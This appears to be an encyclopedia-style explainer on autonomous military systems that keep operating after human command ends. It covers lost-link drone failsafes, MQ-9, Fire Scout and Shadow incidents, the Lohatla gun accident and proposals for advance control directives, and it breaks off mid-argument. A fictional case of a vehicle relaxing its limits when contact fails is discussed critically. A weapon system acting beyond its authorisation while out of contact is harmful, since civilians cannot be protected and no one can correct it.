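# Human authority over autonomous military and security systems that keep operating after command ends

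## What it means for command to end while a system keeps running

Some military and security systems keep sensing, moving, defending or attacking after the people who authorised them can no longer direct them. The radio link may have failed, the commander may have died, the order may have expired, or the war may have ended. Landmines are a familiar example, since a mine can still explode when someone steps on it decades after the army that laid it has left. A loitering munition, a small armed aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into, raises the same problem within minutes if an enemy jams its radio. A gun that defends a ship against missiles, a robot sentry on a border, or software that guards a network can also raise this problem.

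In a military chain of command, someone entitled by rank or office gives an order and others carry it out. At each step, a person can ask what the order meant, notice that circumstances have changed, or call off the operation. A system that keeps running after the chain breaks is still following an order, but nobody is left who can change it.

### Autonomous weapons and the loop

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon system that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further human input. (To "engage" a target is to attack it or otherwise act against it.) The US Department of Defense has a very similar definition, and *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) treats it as the standard view. The US definition covers weapons that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", expressly including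 those that an operator supervises and can override.

Lundgren and Wood point out that this definition covers landmines, missile interceptors and missiles that home in on radars, some of them decades old. They think it is too broad for most purposes. They also object that a definition based on what a system "can" do excludes a weapon whenever it malfunctions, so their own version adds the words "if properly functioning". The breadth is useful for studying what happens after command ends, since a mine and a jammed drone raise much the same question. The added words are useful too, because they keep a weapon with a broken receiver, one of the main concerns, within the definition.

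The British defence ministry once defined "autonomous" more narrowly, reserving the word for systems able to understand higher-level intent, and could then state that it had no such weapons. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a continuing policy debate in Washington in which no one can agree on what the term means.

In September 2026, government experts meeting in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed on a description of *lethal* autonomous weapon systems. It resembles the American one but adds that the engagement can result in loss of life. The lawyer Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), points to the phrase "operating together", which the experts used for the weapon and its technological components. In a network, one sensor may pick out a candidate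 target, a second machine may validate it and a third may fire, and these roles can shift with the circumstances. No one can then specify in advance which machines make up "the weapon". Anyone who wants to stop such a network must first work out which machines should get the order.

Autonomy also describes individual functions more than whole machines. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) criticize people for going from calling a function autonomous to calling the whole system autonomous. A drone may fly itself home and still need a person to approve every shot. Whether a system keeps running after command ends must therefore be answered separately for each of its functions.

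People usually describe human involvement by reference to a loop, meaning the cycle of finding a target, deciding and acting:

- With a human **in the loop**, the weapon cannot fire until a person acts. UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a background page from the UN's disarmament office, gives a related example of AI as a mere assistant: software that draws an operator's eye to objects in a camera image and has no capacity to respond to them.
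- With a human **on the loop**, the system can act by itself while a person watches and can step in.
- With the human **out of the loop**, the system selects and engages without anyone stepping in after activation.

The line between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" is blurry. *Warfare* (2026), a short encyclopedia entry, considers a sentry gun that fires at anything moving inside a zone. A commander can switch it off, but the entry does not count her as on the loop, because the gun both selects and engages targets once it is active. The entry puts the US Navy's Phalanx gun in the same class because a person may be able to oversee it but cannot match its speed.

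"On the loop" and "out of the loop" describe a person's relation to a machine, which can change while the machine and its software stay the same. If the link to a supervised weapon fails, the human goes from being on the loop to being out of it. If the link fails on a weapon that needs a person's approval for each shot, the weapon cannot fire unless someone has programmed an exception for a lost link.

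### Authority, authorisation and permission

Much confusion about these systems comes from running together three things that sit in different places.

Legal authority is the entitlement to give orders about the use of force. People such as commanders and operators hold it by virtue of their office and the law behind it. An authorisation is a decision by such a person that a system may carry out certain actions within stated limits. The permission state is an engineering fact about the system, namely the set of actions that its software will carry out at a given moment without new human input. The term comes from Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, who opens by stating that an autonomous weapon "does not possess legal authority".

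In a hypothetical case, a colonel authorises a loitering munition at six in the morning to attack artillery inside a marked area until eight. Technicians load the area and a description of the guns into the software, but nobody enters the time limit. When the authorisation expires at eight, the permission state in the software does not change, so the munition will still attack a gun at ten past. The colonel has kept her authority throughout, but the weapon can still act on a decision of hers that has expired.

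The software's permission to attack can also end before the human authorisation does. At seven, smoke degrades the camera picture and the software withdraws its own permission, although the authorisation still has an hour to run. Oktenli treats this as correct behaviour, but says he does not propose giving software any legal command authority. He wants the conditions under which it acts to be written down so that lawyers and testers can examine them before anyone uses the weapon.

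### How command ends

Command over a system ends when no one with valid authority over it can reach it.

The simplest case is a lost link. Jamming, terrain or a broken antenna cuts the channel, but the commander keeps her post and her authority, and the weapon is still carrying out a standing order. A recall that never arrives looks similar from the control room but is worse in law, because the commander has withdrawn the order and only the permissions stored in the weapon remain.

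Armies plan for the death or replacement of a commander. Authority normally passes to a deputy or successor, and if that person has the link to the system, command has not ended. The danger is that the successor may lack the access codes or may not know that the munition is in the air.

A lapsed authorisation does not end command if a commander can still reach the weapon, because she can renew the order or recall the weapon. A ceasefire withdraws permission to attack from a whole force at once, including systems nobody at headquarters is thinking about, but commanders keep full authority to switch systems off. Either event ends command if the link to the weapon is also broken.

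The last possibility is that the state or armed group itself ceases to exist. Then no one is at the top of the chain of command, and former officers no longer hold their positions, though a former technician may well still have a working password to the system.

Two questions sort these cases: can anyone reach the system, and does anyone still hold valid authority over it?

| | Someone can reach the system | Nobody can reach the system |
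|---|---|---|
| **Someone holds valid authority** | A ship's crew watches its missile-defence gun and can switch it off. Command continues. | An enemy jams the link to a loitering munition. Its commander is alive and in post, and cannot call it back. |
| **Nobody holds valid authority** | A government has collapsed and no successor has taken over. A technician can still log in to its border sentry guns. | A minefield remains after the army that laid it, and the state behind that army, have disappeared. |

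A "yes" to both questions is reassuring only if both answers refer to the same people. Suppose the colonel's superiors dismiss her, but her crew stay loyal to her and keep the control station. Her successor now has the authority to direct the weapon, but the crew control the link to it. Unless they obey him, command has ended, even though the answer to both questions is still "yes".

A technician with the password could easily justify shutting the guns down but would struggle to justify aiming them, and the same login may allow both. A jammed communications link may recover within a minute. An abandoned minefield can't receive orders, even from someone who acquires the authority to give them, so somebody has to dig up the mines.

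### The rules that bind the people

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs attacks with any weapon. Much of it is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Three of its rules matter throughout this subject.

*Distinction* requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker expects. *Precautions in attack* means taking all feasible steps to spare civilians: checking the target, choosing the weapon and timing carefully, giving warning where circumstances permit, and cancelling or suspending the attack if it becomes apparent that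 the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

These judgements can become outdated quickly. A bridge that is worth destroying on Monday, despite some risk to the houses beside it, may not be worth destroying on Tuesday, when the enemy column has already crossed. The duty to cancel an attack presupposes a person who can find out about the change and still act. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft by the CCW's expert group that its September 2026 report has since replaced, says that the law places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". People therefore keep their obligations when command ends, but they may have lost the means of meeting them.

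The CCW is the treaty under which governments have spent more than ten years discussing how these rules apply to autonomous weapons. It restricts or bans particular kinds of conventional weapon through separate protocols. Its 128 parties meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, so a few objectors can block a decision. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), a proposal to start treaty negotiations failed this way in November 2026, with the United States and Russia among the opponents. The parties instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to work out an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

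Participants in this debate disagree about what a weapon may do after its commander stops communicating with it. In a United Nations transcript, Turkey said it understands that the agreed references to human control do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Annett and Giordano argue that human command must keep the capacity to intervene, redirect or terminate at every level, and that choosing and engaging a target requires immediate human approval. On their view, a weapon that keeps attacking after its link has failed is a design error, whereas on Turkey's reading it could be lawful if the order that launched it was good enough.

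### Stop, continue with less, or continue in full

Someone has to decide beforehand what a system will do when command ends. If the designer never considers this, the design will still determine it by accident. There are three basic defaults.

The system can stop when command ends. This is the easiest default to explain and to defend in law, but it can be dangerous. A ship's missile defence that shuts down leaves the crew exposed. An aircraft cannot simply stop, so it has to land, fly home, circle until the fuel is gone, or crash, and an armed one may end up in a field with a live warhead. An enemy who learns that jamming switches weapons off will also jam all the time to create a safe area, the "sanctuary" in the objection that Oktenli sets out to answer.

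Continuing in full removes that reward, because the mission survives the jamming. But the authorisation may become outdated while the system runs. Civilians may move into the area or a ceasefire may begin, and nobody can update the system. If the software has misidentified a class of targets, the system can repeat the mistake until it runs out of ammunition or power. Oktenli replies to the sanctuary objection that full authority on degraded evidence "simply converts uncertainty into permission". Some nuclear systems go further and are fail-deadly, meaning that loss of command leads to the use of force or makes it easier.

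Oktenli prefers a middle option, in which the weapon continues with fewer functions. It loses permission to engage but can still navigate, sense, track a target, relay data or return to a set area. The weapon might still be allowed to attack some classes of target if several independent onboard sensors agree, while others would require new confirmation from outside.

This middle course is complex because planners have to choose in advance which functions survive and set a rule for restoring permissions. If full permission returns as soon as the link reconnects for a second or one clean position fix comes in, an enemy who switches a jammer on and off gains some influence over when the weapon may fire. Oktenli proposes withdrawing permissions immediately and restoring them slowly, based on evidence that persists.

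American policy only partly settles what a weapon should do after it loses contact with its operator. According to Oktenli, Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, calls for a system to break off an engagement or get more input from its operator when it cannot finish within its limits of time, area and other conditions. If the link is down, the system cannot ask the operator, so it can only break off. But the clause applies only when a limit is breached, so it does not cover a weapon that has lost contact and is still within its limits.

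The sensible default depends on why command ended. Keeping a reduced set of functions makes sense if the link will probably recover in a minute, but almost any continued attack is wrong if the war is over. The software may register only that no message has arrived, whether the cause is a nearby jammer, a destroyed headquarters, or a peace agreement reached an hour ago. A default that engineers chose for jamming will therefore also take effect when the war has ended.

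## How systems continue when contact is lost

Unmanned aircraft often lose contact with their operators, but this is seldom serious. According to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), the aircraft normally circles where it is until its operators restore the link, which they almost always do soon. It follows a plan stored on board before the link failed. Small commercial drones and large military ones follow much the same sequence. The software monitors the link, waits for a set time after losing it, then follows the stored plan until contact returns or the fuel or battery runs out.

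### The lost-link sequence

The crew of a remotely flown aircraft sends commands over an uplink and receives pictures and flight data over a downlink. On the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed American drone, only the loss of the uplink starts the emergency routine, according to the US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* into a 2017 crash. If the downlink alone fails, the crew can't see what the aircraft is doing, but the aircraft's software detects no problem. The crew's checklist therefore calls for switching off the uplink, which makes the aircraft follow its stored plan.

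Most systems wait before they react, because a hill or a badly angled antenna can briefly interrupt a signal. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, lets the owner set how long the drone waits after losing its data link, according to the manual page *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*. An older PX4 guide describes a further pause, during which the drone holds its position to give the user time to notice. *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, a page in the drone manufacturer DeltaQuad's manual, gives a default wait of 60 seconds. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 1.7 kilometres in that time, still following its last instructions.

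When the timer runs out, the software carries out whichever action the owner selected before the flight. PX4 offers these:

- **Hold:** stay in the area. A DeltaQuad aircraft orbits the spot until DeltaQuad's separate low-battery routine takes over.
- **Return:** fly to a set landing place. This is DeltaQuad's default, and the company notes that many local laws require it.
- **Land:** come down immediately.
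- **Disarm or terminate:** shut down the motors or the flight controls, wherever the aircraft happens to be.
- **Disabled:** ignore the loss and carry on.

The MQ-9 has a more elaborate plan, which the Air Force calls an emergency mission. It is a list of waypoints that the crew sends to the aircraft and has to keep up to date during the flight. On 6 May 2017, an MQ-9 was flying with an outdated plan. One crew had flown it by satellite and handed it to a second crew at an undisclosed airfield for landing. The landing pilot sent a new emergency mission, and a message on his screen showed that it was transmitting, but the aircraft never received it. He did not resend it at either of two later opportunities.

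Twenty minutes after the failed transmission, another MQ-9 transmitting at high power on the ground drowned out the downlink. The crew cut the uplink, as the checklist required. The aircraft then climbed and flew away from the airfield because it was still following the first crew's plan, which the landing crew believed they had replaced. The plan's early waypoints led back into the mission area and kept the downlink transmitters off. The first crew's unit could not take over by satellite because the landing pilot had already switched off the satellite modem, a common practice that freed the other crew for new work. People tracked the aircraft on radar and through another drone's camera as it flew off with its wheels down. It ran out of fuel and crashed 2 hours and 13 minutes after the downlink failed. Nobody was hurt, and the manufacturer found no malfunction in the aircraft.

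Regaining contact can be dangerous too. The US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a crash at Kanoya Air Base in Japan describes an MQ-9 that lost its uplink three seconds after touching down on 22 August 2023. As designed, its software applied full power and the aircraft took off again. Six seconds after lift-off the uplink returned, and control passed automatically to the pilot, whose throttle lever was still at idle from the landing. The engine dropped to idle and the aircraft stalled. It hit the runway fifteen seconds after contact returned.

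The crew should have moved the lever to match the automatic setting, or switched off the ground transmitter so that the autopilot kept control. What happened at Kanoya, where no enemy was involved, is another reason to restore a weapon's permissions slowly, as Oktenli proposes. The person who gets control back may not be ready for it.

### Where the permission to use force sits

The lost-link settings in the PX4 and DeltaQuad manuals concern flight, and "disarm" refers to the motors, not a warhead. The MQ-9's emergency mission sets where the aircraft goes and when it uses its transmitters. None of these instructions determine whether a system may attack while out of contact, which depends on where its designers put the permission to attack.

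A drone that needs its crew's approval for each shot can't fire when its uplink fails, but any missile it carries is still live. On 10 July 2011 a Predator, an older American drone, lost its return link over Afghanistan and disappeared with a Hellfire missile aboard, according to the US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* of the loss.

A loitering munition that loses contact can keep attacking within limits that people set beforehand. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, found that people decide in advance how long such a weapon will loiter, over what area, and which category of target it may attack. Losing the link does not change these settings, though designers can make a working link a condition of attack.

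The crew of an automatic air-defence gun gives it permission to fire by selecting a mode. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that most weapons able to pick and engage targets by themselves were defensive. People supervised these weapons, which were meant to fire on their own only when a person had too little time to respond. If the connection between the console and the gun fails, the gun may still have permission to fire.

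Some weapons might even gain the authority to attack without human approval when they lose contact. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, observe that a loitering munition may shift between a mode in which a human authorises the attack and one in which AI executes it, depending on the mission. If designers make the weapon switch to the AI mode when it loses its link, an enemy who jams it removes the need for human approval.

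A drone can sensibly wait a minute after losing contact before turning for home, but a weapon that keeps its permission to attack for that minute could kill someone while nobody can stop it. Designers can time the two separately, following Oktenli in withdrawing permission to attack at once but leaving the route unchanged until the minute is up.

### How long different systems can act alone

How long a system can continue depends mostly on its energy and ammunition, and on how soon its parts wear out. The times below are rough orders of magnitude because models within each class differ widely.

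| Class | Time it can act alone | What ends it | Where permission to attack usually sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile or drone with onboard final guidance | Seconds to minutes | Impact, or an empty tank or battery | In the operator's choice of target before the link fails |
| Loitering munition | Up to several hours | Impact, fuel, battery or a preset time limit | In the area and target types loaded before launch |
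| Sentry gun or automatic air defence | As long as it has power and ammunition | A power cut, an empty magazine or a breakdown | In the mode selected at the console |
| Undersea vehicle | Up to months | Stored energy or a breakdown | In the mission file, if it is armed |
| Mine | Months to decades | A dead battery, decay, clearance or built-in self-deactivation | In the trigger, from the moment someone arms it |
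| Satellite | Years | Propellant or failing hardware | In stored commands, if it can take hostile action |

Onboard final guidance leaves the fewest decisions to the machine. The operator picks a target on the screen, the software locks on to the target's image, and the drone steers itself over the last stretch even if jamming cuts the link. The main risk is that the lock shifts to something nobody chose to attack, such as a car beside the targeted truck.

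The RQ-7 Shadow, a US Army surveillance drone, can fly for nine hours, but its ground station can communicate with it only within about 77 miles, according to Stars and Stripes. A Shadow that loses contact can therefore fly hundreds of miles beyond that range.

A sentry gun stays in one place, so its operators can find it. But a gun on mains power won't run out of fuel, so any limit on how long it runs has to come from its software or from the people responsible for it.

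The lost-link sequence doesn't work well for undersea vehicles. Radio waves penetrate seawater poorly, so a submerged vehicle is out of contact for much of a normal mission, and a timer that treated a minute of silence as an emergency would be useless. Planners have to schedule times for the vehicle to surface and report, and decide what it should do if it misses one. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, using public data through 2024, list Boeing's Orca, a long-range submarine drone for the US Navy, as demonstrated but not yet deployed. Many types of naval mine have even less contact because they have no receiver.

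*Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027*, an opinion piece in The Space Review, imagines an American early-warning satellite that must dodge an approaching spacecraft before anyone on the ground can approve the manoeuvre. The piece attributes much of the problem to signal delay, which is a weak argument because a radio signal takes only about an eighth of a second to travel between the ground and geosynchronous orbit, where the imagined satellite sits. People take far longer to notice the threat, work out its path and get approval. Jamming supports the case better, because no approval can reach a jammed satellite however quickly people decide. The piece also criticises the US Space Force's main doctrine document, in force since April 2025, for not settling who holds authority when a spacecraft acts alone.

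### Jamming in Ukraine and the demand for autonomy

Jamming is so common in Ukraine that operators must plan for lost contact on every mission. Goncharuk (2025) reports in *Chasing True AI Autonomy* that Russian forces have jammed or faked satellite-navigation signals so extensively that Western precision munitions have become far less effective. This also undermines the usual emergency plan, in which a drone that loses contact with its operator flies home. The drone can do this only if it can still determine its position, and jamming may block both the control link and satellite navigation at once.

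Goncharuk concludes that machines need enough onboard intelligence to operate on their own. He quotes Michael Horowitz, an expert on military autonomy, who thinks the war has "demonstrated the utility of AI-enabled weapons and their necessity" where an enemy can easily disrupt remote control. Ukraine is also short of drone pilots, who take at least three months to reach a basic level, and machines that do more by themselves need fewer pilots and less radio contact. Goncharuk runs A19Lab, which develops autonomous systems for drones and robots, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion. But he also criticizes his own industry, because by his definition much of what companies market as autonomous is remote control with some extra features.

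Some of the demand for robots that can continue without contact comes from supply and evacuation work. Nearly 47 percent of Ukraine's ground-robot missions delivered supplies or evacuated wounded soldiers, by Goncharuk's account, and at the end of 2025 people still steered most of these robots remotely. A robot that stops when it loses its link can leave a wounded soldier in the line of fire, so a default that seems cautious could kill the passenger. Software that drove the robot to safety would solve this problem without needing permission to use force.

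There is less evidence of machines choosing their own targets after losing contact. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that the Russian Lancet, a loitering munition, is widely deployed in Ukraine, but say only that it "reportedly" includes autonomous targeting. They say the Estonian THeMIS ground vehicle, also used there, has autonomous navigation and "potentially" autonomous targeting. Their survey marks several such systems as deployed, including the Ukrainian Saker Scout quadcopter, but the label applies to the whole machine. A unit could fly a drone by hand without ever switching on its targeting software.

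Goncharuk also asserts that Russia and China are already building machines that need no satellite navigation, data links "or even instructions", but he names no such machine. He gives good evidence of the jamming, the shortage of pilots and the robots' dependence on remote control. These problems explain why armies want autonomy, but they don't show how often anyone has used it to select a target.

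It is also unclear how well the targeting software would work. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen found that automatic target recognition deteriorated rapidly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. Modern machine learning has improved on older systems, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues still warn that a model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert, and that the error can be hard to detect. An operator with a working video link might notice the error and cancel the attack, but not if jamming has cut the link.

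### Four accidents and their causes

A crash after a lost link may be caused by the link, the stored plan or the machine. Air Combat Command's *MQ-1B ACCIDENT INVESTIGATION RELEASED* attributes a Predator crash on 4 September 2017 to a link that failed and that the crew could not re-establish, for unknown reasons. In June 2015, a fuel leak on another Predator started a fire that damaged both its data link and its flight controls. A better stored plan would not have saved that aircraft because, as the US Air Force investigation explains, it could not fly its lost-link route.

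On 13 September 2009, an MQ-9 Reaper on a combat mission stopped responding to its crew and stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace. According to US Air Forces Central's *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009), a manned American aircraft then "took proactive measures to down the MQ-9", which hit a mountain in the remote north. The statement mentions no civilian casualties.

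The fuller version comes from leaked Pentagon documents, which the New York Times reported and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* summarised. The drone was armed and heading for Tajikistan. A US F-15E fighter knocked out its engine with a Sidewinder missile, and the drone's controller, who had regained control at the last minute, deliberately steered it into the mountainside.

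The operators clearly lost contact with the armed drone. Its stored plan probably failed too, since a sound one would hardly have sent it across a border, and The Register reported that the aircraft had not followed its safety protocols. Nobody has publicly established the cause. *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* (Harwood) reports that an Air Force spokesman declined to speculate and promised an investigation, but the findings do not appear to be public.

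On 2 August 2010, the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. FlightGlobal (2010) reported that it should have returned to base but veered northwest into restricted airspace around Washington. It flew 23 miles in the wrong direction before the operators switched to another ground station, regained control and landed it. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* put it about 40 miles from the city, much farther away than The Register's headline suggested.

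The Navy blamed a "software anomaly". According to The Register, a command apparently reached the helicopter just as its lost-link routine was starting, and cancelled the routine. The lost link was an ordinary fault, and the helicopter could still fly and respond to commands. The failure was in the software that should have started the contingency plan. The Navy grounded its Fire Scouts and wrote a software correction. Military Periscope's *Fire Scout UAVs Ready To Return To Flight* (2010) reported that flights would resume in Arizona on 20 September.

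On 31 January 2017, soldiers at Fort Huachuca in Arizona launched an RQ-7 Shadow drone and lost contact with it almost at once. They searched nearby, found nothing, and concluded that it had probably broken up. CBS News' *Army drone missing from Arizona found in Colorado* reported that a hiker found it nine days later in a tree in the mountains west of Denver. It had flown about 630 miles. Radar had tracked it for roughly 400 miles over five hours and ten minutes. At that speed the whole flight would have taken a little over eight hours, which fits the drone's nine-hour endurance.

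A Shadow's software can send it back to its launch point when the link fails. A US Air Force flight-approval paper for the same type required crews to load the emergency procedure into the mission plan before launch. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had worked on policy for unmanned systems, told Stars and Stripes that the return programming may have failed and that the drone might have kept to its last heading. The radar track doesn't quite fit a constant heading, because the drone flew east into New Mexico and then turned sharply north. It seems that contact failed and then the contingency plan failed too, but the second failure is an inference. The Army does not appear to have published a finding.

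On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured fifteen during a live-fire exercise at Lohatla. Defence minister Lekota told parliament that the guns were on manual that day, a setting in which the crew aims the gun and clamps the barrels in position (*M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, 2007). Early coverage had blamed automation, and Engadget's *Software glitch investigated as possible cause of deadly robot cannon incident* (2007) repeated a report that the gun had been operating under fully automatic control.

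At Lohatla, eight guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart. The one on the far right jammed, and technicians repaired it. When its crew resumed firing, it swung left and fired along the line. According to the minister's statement, it fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second, while Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) puts the burst at an eighth of a second. Soldiers stood beside the gun throughout and did not need a radio link to reach it, but none of them could have reacted in time.

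The board of inquiry found a mechanical failure. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reported that a connection had broken between the lever for selecting the hand drive and the gearbox that turns the gun. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa about a similar pin failure in another country. The board and the police ruled out software and human negligence. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, also quotes Richard Young, the head of a defence technology company, who was sure there had been negligence. He said the available information suggested that the crew had not fitted the end-stops, which keep the gun from turning beyond a set arc. In Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATHLA REPORT*, the opposition politician Pieter Groenewald raised a similar question about the gun's fixed safety pins and asked the minister about the board's report.

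## How far an order given in advance can reach

A system that has lost contact can act only on decisions that people made earlier. People give an advance authorisation before anyone knows the situation in which the system will act on it. A colonel who approves two hours of attacks on artillery, for example, does not yet know which guns will be there or who will be beside them.

Armies have other ways of deciding things ahead of time:

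- A **standing order** applies until someone cancels it. It tells whoever is on duty how to handle a situation that keeps coming up, such as an unlit boat approaching a harbour at night.
- **Delegation** passes a decision to another person, who makes it when the time comes. Some governments have delegated even the use of nuclear weapons.
- **Commander's intent** is the stated purpose of an operation, which lets subordinates act sensibly when the plan fails.

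Orders given in advance normally rely on a person to carry them out. A sentry with a standing order to fire on unlit boats can see that one is full of refugees and hold fire. Once an autonomous weapon is out of contact, nobody is there to notice the refugees, so whoever authorises it in advance has to anticipate them.

### Putting a commander's intent into software

Suppose a captain has orders to seize a bridge so that a column can cross the river by noon, but she finds the bridge destroyed. Because she knows the column needs to cross, she looks for a ford. A robot that has only the bridge's coordinates would have no basis for doing so.

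Many armies build their command systems around this idea and call it mission command. The commander states what to achieve and why, sets limits, and leaves the method to subordinates. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) trace the practice to the Prussian army and describe two tools that might extend it to machines. Onto4MAT is an ontology, or structured vocabulary, that gives people and machines common terms for a mission, its tasks and its roles. JSwarm is a compact language for guiding groups of robots, whose structure its designers took from Jingulu, an Australian Aboriginal language. With either tool, someone still has to turn the commander's purpose into goals, limits and priorities that software can process.

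A good encoding could give the robot at the ruined bridge the goal of getting the column across by noon, along with several acceptable ways to do it. That would cover the failures somebody foresaw. But if the column has turned back, the robot will keep looking for a ford unless somebody also wrote that the crossing matters only while the column is coming, a condition the captain wouldn't need written down. Hepworth and colleagues write that researchers use questionnaires to measure how well people understand machines, while machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined".

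### The advance control directive

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt 2023), an earlier chapter with the same main title, proposes a more detailed document. Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, models it on the advance care directive, in which a patient records which treatments she would accept or refuse if she became unable to decide. Devitt's "advance control directive" would govern a machine during a set period when people cannot intervene. Her less controversial examples are robots that search tunnels for trapped miners, torpedoes sent to disable a ship, and software that counters cyberattacks. She argues that any autonomous weapon whose use is justified should have such a directive, but she doesn't argue for using any particular weapon.

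A team including the commander, legal advisers, technologists and simulation specialists would prepare the directive. They would simulate the mission at a speed people can follow, slowing down a cyber defence that works in milliseconds and speeding up a long undersea patrol in which almost nothing happens. The commander responsible for preparing and signing the directive would need to know the system intimately. More senior officers would get a summary of the main decision points, and Devitt suggests that the higher commander should accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment.

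Devitt lists nine things a directive might contain, and leaves the details to each country. The directive would describe the machine's range, sensors and weaknesses, and the terrain and weather in which it is reliable. It would state which missions it authorises, the legal obligations that apply, and the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk. It would make the manufacturer responsible for functions built into the machine, and the commander responsible for the behaviour she authorises. It would also cover safety procedures, arrangements for damaged machines, and the records investigators will need afterwards. The list has no separate entry for when the directive ends or how to cancel it, which is a serious omission because the machine may outlast its commander.

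The slow preparation is meant to preserve responsibility. Devitt holds that people are morally responsible for a decision only if they make it freely, know the circumstances and are capable of acting on their judgement. Nobody can meet those conditions during an engagement that lasts a fraction of a second, but a commander might meet them over weeks of simulation. In medicine, a directive carries more legal weight if the patient was well informed and discussed it repeatedly with her doctors. By the same reasoning, a commander who saw only the facts that suited somebody else's agenda could not take full responsibility for what she signed. When contact returns, reviewers could use the machine's records to compare what it did with what the directive allowed.

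### Where the medical comparison breaks down

A patient consents to what will happen to her own body, whereas a commander decides what will happen to other people, who have not consented. Devitt addresses a narrower worry, that commanders take no risk themselves by signing. She answers that they risk blame and moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something they believe was wrong. Those risks give a commander good reason to be careful, but they don't replace the missing consent. A directive for a weapon must therefore get all its authority from the commander's office and the law of armed conflict. Careful preparation can show that the commander met her duties, but it can't make an unlawful attack lawful.

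Patients first used advance care directives, in the 1970s, to refuse treatments such as tube feeding. Comparing a weapon's directive to these therefore works better for the part that lists what the weapon must never attack. If that list is out of date, an army may miss a target, whereas outdated permission to attack can get someone killed.

The patient also has relatives and doctors at the bedside who read her directive, compare it with her actual condition and ask what she would have wanted. No one does this for a weapon that is out of contact.

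Devitt cites extensive evidence that, even with those people present, advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and few conversations go deep enough to cover what actually happens. She replies that machines are easier to constrain than people and won't depart from the agreement later, so commanders may be able to plan some functions acceptably. This is plausible for a rescue robot in a tunnel. But she attributes the failure of medical plans largely to changing circumstances, and a machine that follows an outdated plan exactly doesn't solve that problem.

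### "Meaningful human command"

Devitt also mentions the battle of Goose Green in the 1982 Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. Hepworth and colleagues want to avoid such plans. Under their version of meaningful human command, the commander states an intent and sets limits, and the machine works out its own actions within them. They present this as a replacement for the more common "meaningful human control", which they take to mean direct oversight with the ability to step in. They argue that such oversight gives an enemy a communications link to attack and wastes the speed of autonomous systems.

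In their main example, which is fictional, a commander puts a wounded soldier on a self-driving vehicle bound for a field hospital and chooses a partly hidden route. The commander tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and to report with a recommendation if any deviation will add more than 5% to the journey time. Dust slows the vehicle, which adds 2–3%, so it carries on. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only workable detour adds 7%. The vehicle's report doesn't get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. Contact returns partway along, and the commander approves.

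Taking the detour was probably right. The commander's order required a report but didn't cover what to do if no report could get through, and the purpose of the journey was to save a life. But Hepworth and colleagues describe the vehicle as relaxing its limits because it had lost contact. In a weapon, the same rule would give an enemy a reason to jam communications, and the commander's later approval would matter much less, since nobody can reverse an attack as they might a detour. A safer design would allow the system to relax limits on route and timing when it loses contact, but never limits on the use of force.

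Hepworth and colleagues use the story to revise Robert Bunker's 2020 assessment of which parts of mission command can apply to machines. Bunker answered "yes and no" for commander's intent, orders and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all three to "yes", though they limit initiative to set bounds and still answer "no" for mutual trust. A story in which the vehicle interprets its orders correctly can show what success would look like, but not that any real vehicle would succeed.

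The two proposals also differ on who answers for the result. Devitt wants to tie each action in war to specific people. Hepworth and colleagues place accountability in a team's system of controls, at the level of the whole military unit. That matches how armies work. But if the unit disbands while its machine is still running, it may be hard to say whose machine it is, whereas a signed directive would at least name someone.

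### The case for control without contact

Wood (2026), in the *Ethics and Information Technology* article *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, goes further than either proposal. Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, argues that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even when nobody can guide or stop it after launch. He calls such weapons "off-the-loop". His argument has four main premises:

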